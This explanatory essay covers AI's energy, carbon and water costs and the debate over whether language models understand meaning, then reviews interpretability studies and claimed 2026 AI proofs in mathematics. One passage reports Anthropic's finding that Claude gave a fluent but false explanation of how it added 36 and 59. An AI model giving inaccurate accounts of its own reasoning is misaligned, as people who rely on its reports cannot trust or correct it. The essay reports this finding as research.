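*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that one neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs to find a better one, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person causes about 5 tonnes a year. This estimate drew more attention than any other figure. The search improved English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and would have cost at least $150,000 in rented computing.

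Bender and colleagues expected the reply that companies can buy clean power. They answered that most of the energy behind cloud computing did not come from renewable sources, and that a data centre running on wind power takes it from other possible uses. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm of large English language models. Nobody was building models of that size for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Bender said in UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) that those who benefit are "not the same people" as those who are harmed.

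This argument about fairness doesn't depend on the exact number of tonnes, though the emissions must be large enough to matter. It applies equally to flights, beef and every other source of carbon that mostly serves the rich.

### How the calculation works

To estimate the carbon from training a model, researchers multiply four quantities:

energy (kWh) = power of the hardware (watts) × hours × data-centre overhead ÷ 1,000

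emissions (kg) = energy × carbon intensity of the grid (kg per kWh)

The overhead is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. The world average in 2018 was 1.58, which means that cooling and power conversion added 58% to what the computers used. Carbon intensity depends on how the local grid generates power, so the same job emits far more carbon on coal power than on nuclear or wind.

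Strubell and colleagues applied this to a translation model called Transformer (big), which takes 84 hours to train on eight graphics chips. The chips, with their processors and memory, draw about 1,515 watts:

1,515 × 84 × 1.58 ÷ 1,000 = 201 kWh

201 × 0.433 = 87 kg of carbon dioxide

"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" estimated the emissions from training a large Transformer using the American average at the time for carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. For an architecture search, it changed only the training time, to 274,120 hours, and arrived at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

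### What the estimate got wrong

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the search's emissions from Google's own records. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search. The program had tested designs using a smaller model and an eighth as much text per step, and trained only the winners at full size. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that it tested every design at full size, which alone made their estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's specialised chips and more efficient data centre account for most of the remaining difference.

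| | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × hours | 2,193,000 | 32,600 |
| Watts per chip | 189 | 208 |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | 0.433 | 0.431 |
| Emissions | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

The published figure was therefore 88 times the actual one. Newspapers had added to the error by reporting it as the emissions from training a single model. Engineers run this kind of design search once for a type of problem and then reuse the design. According to Patterson and colleagues, using this design to train a Google chatbot called Meena saved about 48 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted.

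Google had an interest in a low number, and Jeff Dean, who had defended the company's treatment of Gebru, was a co-author. But he and his co-authors describe the error in enough detail for others to check. They also admit that the original article about the search had scattered the necessary information over several sections, and they thank Strubell for suggestions. They support her team's call for researchers to report training time and hardware, and ask them to publish energy use and emissions too.

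Much of the criticism still holds after the correction. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly twice the mistaken figure of 284 tonnes. Bender and colleagues had chosen a bad example, but training a model of the kind they were criticising had already emitted more. Figures for a single training run also leave out the other runs needed to develop a model. When Strubell and colleagues checked the logs of one of their own projects, they found 4,789 runs over about six months. One run of the finished model emitted about 18 kg, and the whole project emitted about 36 tonnes.

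These amounts are small compared with those from other activities. Patterson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's 552 tonnes equal the emissions of about three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York, and that training Google's four largest language models used less than 0.005% of the company's yearly energy. A larger model can also have a smaller footprint. Google's translation model GShard has more than three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3, but it activates only a few of them for each word. Training it took 24 megawatt-hours and emitted 4.3 tonnes.

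GShard also weakens the claim that large models serve only the privileged. It translates from 100 languages into English, and the improvement was greatest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Google's large translation models already handled billions of queries a year in less-resourced languages that together have two billion speakers. However, a translation service is much narrower than the general chatbots on which companies now spend the most.

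In a follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues predicted that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted the best available methods. The prediction depends on that adoption and covers only training.

### From training to use

After a company trains a model once, the public may use it billions of times. Bender and colleagues noted that inference, or running a trained model to answer requests, might use more energy than training in the long run. Nvidia and Amazon estimated in 2019 that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work.

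Training GPT-3 used about as much energy as generating 3.8 billion short chatbot answers, at a typical recent estimate of 0.34 watt-hours each. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024. At that rate, answering users would take as much energy as the training in less than four days.

In August 2025, Google published the most detailed figures for a working product. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power drawn by the machines behind the Gemini chatbot. They found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, about as much as nine seconds of television. Of this, 0.14 Wh went to the AI chips, 0.06 to the processors and memory beside them, 0.02 to machines kept idle for busy periods, and 0.02 to cooling and other overhead. The same prompt emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent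 and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water.

Google left out training, the networks that carry a prompt to the data centre, and the user's own device. Elsworth and colleagues calculated a median by ranking their models by average energy per prompt and reporting the average for whichever model served the middle prompt. They chose a median because a few long or inefficient requests use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort a mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user's prompt but wrong for calculating the total, because the energy of all prompts equals their number multiplied by the mean, which Google did not publish.

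The carbon figure includes a credit for the clean power Google buys. With that credit, Google's electricity emitted 94 grams per kWh in 2024, compared with 345 for the grids that supplied it. At the grid rate, the median prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, three times as much.

Elsworth and colleagues also report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. This is good news, and defenders of AI often quote it, but Google's own figures also imply that the median prompt to its chatbot used about 8 Wh in May 2024. That is more than the 3 Wh that the researcher Alex de Vries estimated for ChatGPT in 2023, a figure people now cite as an example of exaggeration.

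Estimates of energy use for short answers have converged. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to count the same equipment. Five independent estimates for ordinary chatbot use lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. There is much less evidence for longer tasks.

| Request | Energy (Wh) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 | Median, not mean; no training |
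| Average ChatGPT prompt, 2025 (Sam Altman of OpenAI) | 0.34 | No method given |
| Answer from a reasoning model (Bahi) | 4.7 (1.1–34) | Nine of ten estimates come from one modelling study |
| Short video clip (Bahi) | 124 (4.3–944) | Open models only |
| One task for a coding agent (Bahi) | 150 (60–290) | One analyst's usage records |

A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and each step takes energy. An agent makes many calls to a model and rereads a growing record of its work each time. In one set of measurements, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working step by step used 63 times as much energy per unit of output as a server kept busy with many requests at once. No provider has published measurements for its agents. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, calls agents' energy use "largely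 unexplored" and suggests measuring energy per successful task, since using less energy is not a saving if the agent fails.

### The total

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 415 billion kilowatt-hours, in 2024, around 1.5% of all electricity. It projects 945 TWh by 2030 in its base case. The consultancy Gartner estimates 447 TWh for 2025 and projects more than 1,200 TWh by 2030.

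Data centres use most of their electricity for work other than AI, such as storing files, streaming films and processing payments. In *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, July 2026), the data scientist Hannah Ritchie puts their share of the world's electricity at about 1.5%. Using IEA data, she attributes a third of that to centres built for AI, so AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025.

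Other estimates for 2025 are higher. The International Data Center Authority reports that data centers' power consumption grew 17%, to nearly 2% of the world's electricity (Storrow, 2026, *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*). The Statistical Review of World Energy gives 788 TWh (cited in Bayern Innovativ, 2026, *What impact does AI have on electricity consumption?*). The gap between that figure and Gartner's 447 TWh is more than twice Ritchie's estimate for all of AI, so anyone who quotes a precise percentage for AI is overstating what is known.

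The totals can't be derived from the figures per request either. Bahi calculates that a billion short answers a day need a steady 14 megawatts, or about 0.12 TWh a year. A third of Gartner's total would be roughly 150 TWh. More companies and more users account for some of the difference, but most of it must come from something other than short chatbot answers, such as training, idle machines, video, agents or AI that runs inside other products. A person who stops asking a chatbot questions saves very little energy, but that doesn't show that the industry uses little.

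Agents could quickly raise AI's electricity use. If a billion people each used twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, Bahi's figures imply an average draw of 63 gigawatts, about as much as all data centres are expected to need in 2026. He offers this as an illustration of scale rather than a forecast, and his figure for agents is the weakest in his collection. Meanwhile, the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

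Data centres' electricity use is also concentrated in certain places, which world averages don't show. Data centres use 5% of electricity in the United States and more than 20% in some states, according to Our World in Data's *Economic inequality, AI energy use, Hannah Ritchie’s book, and more* (2026). Regions with such a high share may need new power stations and lines, and other customers may have to help pay for them.

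### Whether efficiency will help

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) doubt that engineering improvements such as Google's 33-fold gain will solve the problem. Sasha Luccioni works at Hugging Face, Emma Strubell made the 2019 estimate, and Kate Crawford studies the social effects of AI at Microsoft Research. They argue that the debate has concentrated on direct effects, such as the power a data centre uses, and neglected what happens when AI becomes cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call this a rebound effect.

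According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires both improved efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people use noticeably more when the price falls. Total energy rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the energy per request shrinks. A service answering 100 million prompts a day at 8 Wh each would use 800 megawatt-hours a day. After a 33-fold improvement in efficiency, it could answer 3.3 billion prompts a day with the same energy. Users can also cancel the gain without sending more requests if each request needs more energy. On Bahi's figures, one task for a coding agent uses as much energy as 440 short answers.

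Google's electricity use grew between 2023 and 2024 while its software became more efficient. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites the company's warning that rising demand from AI may make it harder to cut emissions. But the efficiency gains didn't necessarily cause the growth. Models also became more capable over those years, and investors spent heavily on AI, so demand might have grown nearly as much without the efficiency gains.

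Reviewers disagree about how strong the evidence for the rebound effect is. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls it one of the "most empirically supported" ways AI harms the environment. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) finds that research on such system-wide effects is still limited and mostly conceptual. For AI in particular, the second judgement seems more accurate, because a proper test would need records of prices and use that companies keep private.

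A rebound in use doesn't always cancel out the savings from efficiency. Patterson and colleagues cite a study in *Science* which found that the world's data centres had increased their computing capacity by 550% since 2010 and their energy use by only 6%. Much of this efficiency gain came from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms into large modern facilities. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that AI companies already use such facilities, so they can't make the same saving again. Patterson and colleagues also concede in a footnote that cheaper training might lead more people to train models, but they think this is a better risk than keeping the models inefficient. They have a point, since people benefit if they get 33 times as many answers for the same energy.

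The value of that gain depends on how useful the answers are. In November 2026 the journalist Gil Duran interviewed Gebru about data centres and, summarising her view, said they "aren't really necessary" (Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*). If she is right, using few resources per request doesn't justify the data centres, because those resources are still wasted. Whether she is right depends on the worth of the goal for which companies build them, which is a separate question from how much electricity they use. In the same interview Gebru recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. By her account, he answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could.

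### The dispute over water

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. According to Epoch AI, a liquid coolant in modern data centres carries this heat from the servers to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Cooling takes less electricity when operators let some of that water evaporate, so a company can reduce its use of either water or electricity by using more of the other.

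Published figures for the water used by a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 used half a litre for 10 to 50 answers of medium length, or 10–50 millilitres each. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for an answer from its own chatbot, while Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported 0.26 millilitres. The Google team multiplied the energy used by the computers by the company's average of 1.15 litres per kWh. They counted only water consumed at the data centre, not the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. Ren's team included power stations, and Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment with a wider scope. The estimates also cover different models and years, so Google's lower figure doesn't show that the higher ones are wrong.

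Writers also confuse withdrawal with consumption. A facility withdraws water from a river or a water main, consumes part of it through evaporation and returns the rest. Google's data centres consume about 80% of the water they withdraw, but many power stations return nearly all of theirs.

Andy Masley, a blogger who has directed an effective altruism group in Washington, DC, has made the most persistent case against alarm over water. He objects that critics treat withdrawn water as lost, count water unfit for drinking alongside tap water, and quote large totals without comparing them with water use by farms, factories or golf courses. In 2025 he found a serious mistake in *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. She had written that a data centre planned by Google in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, might use more than a thousand times as much water as the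 town's population. The figure for the town was a thousand times too low because litres had been confused with cubic metres. Hao acknowledged the error and issued a correction.

Masley's comparisons are sound for the world as a whole and for individual users worried about how much water a chatbot uses, but they are less useful for judging the effect on a particular river basin. Even with the right units, the data center in Cerrillos would have been a very large user of water in a region with a long drought. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed its permit because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google then said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

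### A local case: Memphis

Air pollution from generators can matter more to neighbours than water use or carbon emissions. In 2024 Musk's company xAI opened a data centre, Colossus, in south Memphis, Tennessee, before the local grid could supply all its power. The company brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air permits, claiming an exemption for temporary equipment. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines, and thermal images suggested that 33 were running. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The nearest neighbourhoods include Boxtown, which is historically Black and already had heavy industry around it.

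In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. Tests the city had commissioned in June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The use of unpermitted generators is therefore better documented than any harm to health. Still, Memphis fits the argument of Bender and colleagues more closely than the Maldives do, because the link there is between one company's machines and one district's air, and does not depend on the global climate.

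### What companies would have to publish

By Bahi's count, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral have released figures per request, and Mistral's cover emissions and water but not energy. To settle how much energy AI uses, companies would need to report each product's total electricity use, its number of requests, and both the mean and median energy per request, with training, idle machines and agents listed separately. For agents, the largest unknown is the energy needed to reread stored text, which no provider discloses. The analyst behind Bahi's estimate had to guess that it was between 1% and 25% of the energy for new text.

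Carbon figures should appear both with and without credit for purchased clean power. Company-wide averages for water are of little use. Residents need to know how much water each site withdraws and consumes in the driest months, whether it comes from the drinking supply, and how much more is used by the power stations that supply the site. They also need to know how long any on-site generators run and what they emit. To test the rebound argument, economists would need several years of data on prices and use, to compare what happened after efficiency gains with what happened when only the models improved.

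Companies have so far promised much less. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, 37 of them joined a group of countries in the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which intends to develop standards for measuring and reporting energy use. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* objects that these commitments are voluntary and that companies' own reports often miss rebound effects, and it argues for a legal duty to disclose.

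## Whether language models understand or only imitate

Whether the models justify their cost depends partly on what they can do. Before the Parrots paper, Bender wrote *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a program trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces the argument to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. The article won a prize at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

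### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, pixels or movements of the mouth. Meaning, for them, is a relation between form and something outside language. People speak for a purpose, perhaps to inform somebody, to ask for something or just to be sociable, and Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I the set of intents, then meaning is a relation

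M ⊆ E × I

M is a set of pairs (e, i), where the expression e can evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

They distinguish intent from conventional meaning, which an expression keeps in every context. "It's cold in here" always describes the temperature, but the speaker may want somebody to close the window. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s. A listener first works out this meaning, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker to infer the intent i. If someone says that a photographer asked her to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to infer that she means the pose with one hand inside the coat.

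A collection of text contains only expressions, not the intents behind them or the objects and facts that their conventional meanings are about. Bender and Koller conclude that a program trained on text alone has too little information to learn how expressions relate to either.

### The octopus test

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics. Over time O learns to predict B's replies to A and notices which words appear in similar contexts. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

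As long as A makes small talk, O can pass for B, because such messages mainly need to sound coherent and friendly. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. O can't build the catapult because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to. But it has seen these words used in much the same way as "mango" and "nail", and B often answered messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends that reply, and A is satisfied because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

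Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learns to imitate people's messages without understanding them, then receives a plea for help from someone being attacked by a bear. When they gave GPT-2 the same plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They didn't think more text would help, because people keep wanting to say new things about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

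Bender and Koller describe two further thought experiments that don't call for clever advice. In one, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but not on what any program does when it runs. It then has to give a program's output. In the other, a model is trained on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect them, and has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They call both tests ridiculous, because the training data lacks what the model would need. They add that children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by hearing a person in the room but not by hearing a recording.

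The octopus story combines a principle about meaning with a prediction about performance, and the prediction now looks wrong. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can suggest how to build a catapult. Bender and Koller argued that the amount of text made no difference, so they cannot explain this success by saying that chatbots were trained on far more text about bears than O could have found in two people's small talk.

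### From the octopus to the parrot

In the Parrots paper, Bender and colleagues used this argument to warn about how people read a model's output. People who read a text imagine what its writer knows and wants, even if they have never met the writer, and they do the same when the text comes from a model. Bender and colleagues argue that no intent, model of the world or model of the reader lies behind such output, so its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

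This illusion can hurt people. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so readers had no sign of the mistake. Bender and colleagues also feared that extremists would fill message boards with invented sympathisers to make recruits feel less alone. Synthetic text can enter a conversation without a human writer who can be held responsible for false statements.

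The warning requires only that the output is fluent, sometimes wrong and hard to check, so it doesn't depend on the theory of meaning. The translation would have been just as dangerous if the software had understood Arabic but made the same mistake.

"Stochastic parrot" now stands for three claims that people often treat as one: that a model's words have no meaning to it, that it cannot handle anything unlike its training text, and that its output is unreliable. None of these claims implies the others. Digits have no meaning to a pocket calculator, yet it reliably adds numbers that nobody has added before. A person may understand every word of a contract and still give bad advice about it.

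### Whether text alone can give words meaning

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Someone who has never met a widow still knows a good deal about the word "widow" if they know that a widow once had a spouse, that the spouse died and that she may marry again. A model could learn these relations from text. Bender and Koller's answer draws on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

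Another reply concerns reference, the link between a word and the thing it names. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to models. Models are trained on text by people who used "elm" for elms, so the word may still refer to elms when a model produces it. The reply works only if a program can belong to a linguistic community, and some philosophers think membership requires an intention to use words as others do. Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that the model wants to communicate anything.

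The most important reply comes from Bender and Koller's own concessions. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. They accept that a program might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from conversations marked as successful or unsuccessful. They also accept that it might learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, which specify the output code should give for a certain input, if its developers had equipped it to interpret the tests.

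Today's chatbots receive much of this additional information. Many train on images as well as text, and post-training adds ratings of whether an answer did what the user wanted and rewards for code that runs correctly. The octopus argument, read strictly, therefore no longer applies to most of the systems people use. This does not prove that these systems understand language, since a rating records very little of what somebody meant. But critics now need a further argument to show why such training is not enough.

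### What researchers found inside the models

The Parrots paper's claim that no "model of the world" underlies the output can be tested. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. The network was given neither a board nor the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained probes, separate small programs designed to read information from a network's internal activity, and these could usually identify what was on each square.

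A probe may find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity so that a disc appeared to have changed colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for some positions that cannot occur in a real game. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that a much simpler probe worked if it was used to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white.

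Othello is an easy case, because the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas no collection of sentences fully describes the world. Two later studies examined models trained on ordinary language. Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2 models as they processed the places' names. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how one version of Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the internal activity that represented Texas with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model had combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, rather than just completing a familiar phrase.

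Lindsey and colleagues were studying their employer's product, and by their own estimate the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found a case that supports Bender's warning to readers, in which the model gave a fluent but false explanation of a correct answer. When they asked it how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Internally, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

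Internal models can also be faulty. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi routes through New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its routes contained streets that do not exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced detours. Together, these experiments refute the general claim that predicting text can't produce any model of the world. They don't show that models intend to communicate, and none was designed to test this.

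### Whether models can go beyond their training text

In 2020 there were good reasons to doubt that models could generalise to problems unlike those in their training data. Bender and Koller cite two studies of BERT, an early Google language model that had done surprisingly well on tests of reasoning. In one, BERT had to judge arguments. Its score fell to chance when researchers added examples that negated part of the originals, so that certain words no longer gave away the answer. In the other, BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it had relied on how many words they shared. By that rule, "the doctor was paid by the actor" implies that the doctor paid the actor. BERT did much worse than chance on a test designed to defeat this shortcut.

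Recent results are very different. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile reduced the set from 50 problems to 43 and corrected errors, which affected 42% of problems across all the FrontierMath tiers. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the others, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

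ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to the octopus's emergency. A model has to play unfamiliar games without instructions and work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9% with a harness that has features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

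The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, while the higher one shows what the model can do with better software around it. Developers can practise on similar games beforehand, and people also dispute whether any such test measures general ability. Still, a program that could only repeat patterns from text would have trouble with either version.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real programming problems, shows why benchmark scores need checking. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. Of the 138 often-failed problems it examined, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The results are therefore not good evidence for the companies that advertised them or for critics who took the failures as proof of incompetence.

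### The mathematical results

Open problems in mathematics avoid part of this difficulty, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. Alberto reports in *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still placed models at about the level of contest problems. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

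On 8 September OpenAI claimed a much bigger result, according to TechCentral.ie's *Stokes, spoilers and the rise of ‘vibe mathing’* (2026). The company said about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and had shown that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. This problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's result covers a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

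Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the seven problems. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all of these zeros have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood series at the negative even integers. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and a month before the proof the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

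Alpöge published the proof only as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, with no version that a person could read. A small program called the kernel tests every step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in the others. Lean uses strict rules rather than probability, so this check is much stronger than asking one chatbot to review another.

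Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement is the famous problem. Reviewers therefore used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and ran the proof through separate checkers. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. A self-described physics graduate student claimed to have found a fatal flaw, and some AI sceptics spread her claim, but Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) reports that experts still consider the proof sound.

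| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in the forced Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | 8 September | Checked in Lean; mathematicians thought it appeared correct but had not fully vetted it by 20 November |
| No zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8, or in a weaker version 11/12 (OpenAI) | 30 September and 5 October | Specialists were still reviewing the arguments in late October; one believed the 11/12 paper was correct |
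| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Verified in Lean by outside groups; no person yet fully understands the proof |
| Generalised Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Alpöge reports his own Lean check; the joint certification covers only the classical hypothesis |

kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, warned in October against confusing OpenAI's results on the zeta function with the full hypothesis. Alpöge's proof has since settled whether they are true. If every relevant zero has real part 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI's arguments for its results could still contain mistakes.

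These proofs built on earlier work by mathematicians. OpenAI and a rival team, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, both relied on a strategy by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster asked whether his drafts, which he had worked on using an OpenAI tool, could have influenced OpenAI's model. The company first said it could not rule this out, then said two days after its announcement that an investigation had ruled it out. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge adapted Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. By his own account, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he combined two ideas in a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to a comparable situation, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

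The only evidence for this division of labour is the word of an Anthropic employee, who announced the result the day after the company's shares began trading. The proof's validity doesn't depend on his account. Mathematicians also build on earlier work, so borrowing from Stepanov doesn't distinguish imitation from discovery. These models are not "parrots" if the word means systems that can only recombine passages they have seen.

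The results come from fields where a computer can check the answer. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who finds the Riemann proof alarming, concluded that its methods should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test". The results are weaker evidence about tasks such as settling a family quarrel or judging whether a research question is worth asking.

### Whether people can rely on the output

Alpöge's own project shows the difference between checked and unchecked work most clearly. Claude's proof passed Lean, but a machine-generated draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. He wrote his public account of Claude's steps from a machine-written summary. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims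 he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he warned in a footnote that this account "might make zero sense" and that the code should settle any doubt. He trusted the code because Lean had checked it, and was wary of the fluent summary, much as Bender would advise.

OpenAI has given a similar warning about a large collection of mathematical papers that it released in October, all written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledged that those without them could contain errors. Aaronson (2026) counts 372 papers in *The Mathocalypse*, while The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts.

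Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and stronger models have come out since. The original researchers may also have preferred their own approach. But they knew the subject well enough to recognise poor research, and a customer who buys a finished report often does not.

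A correct answer may also be of limited use. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," Tao said of the Riemann proof, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Mathematicians value a proof mainly because it explains why something is true and gives them ideas for other problems. Alpöge expects them to simplify this one soon, but until then they know that the hypothesis is true and can't say why.

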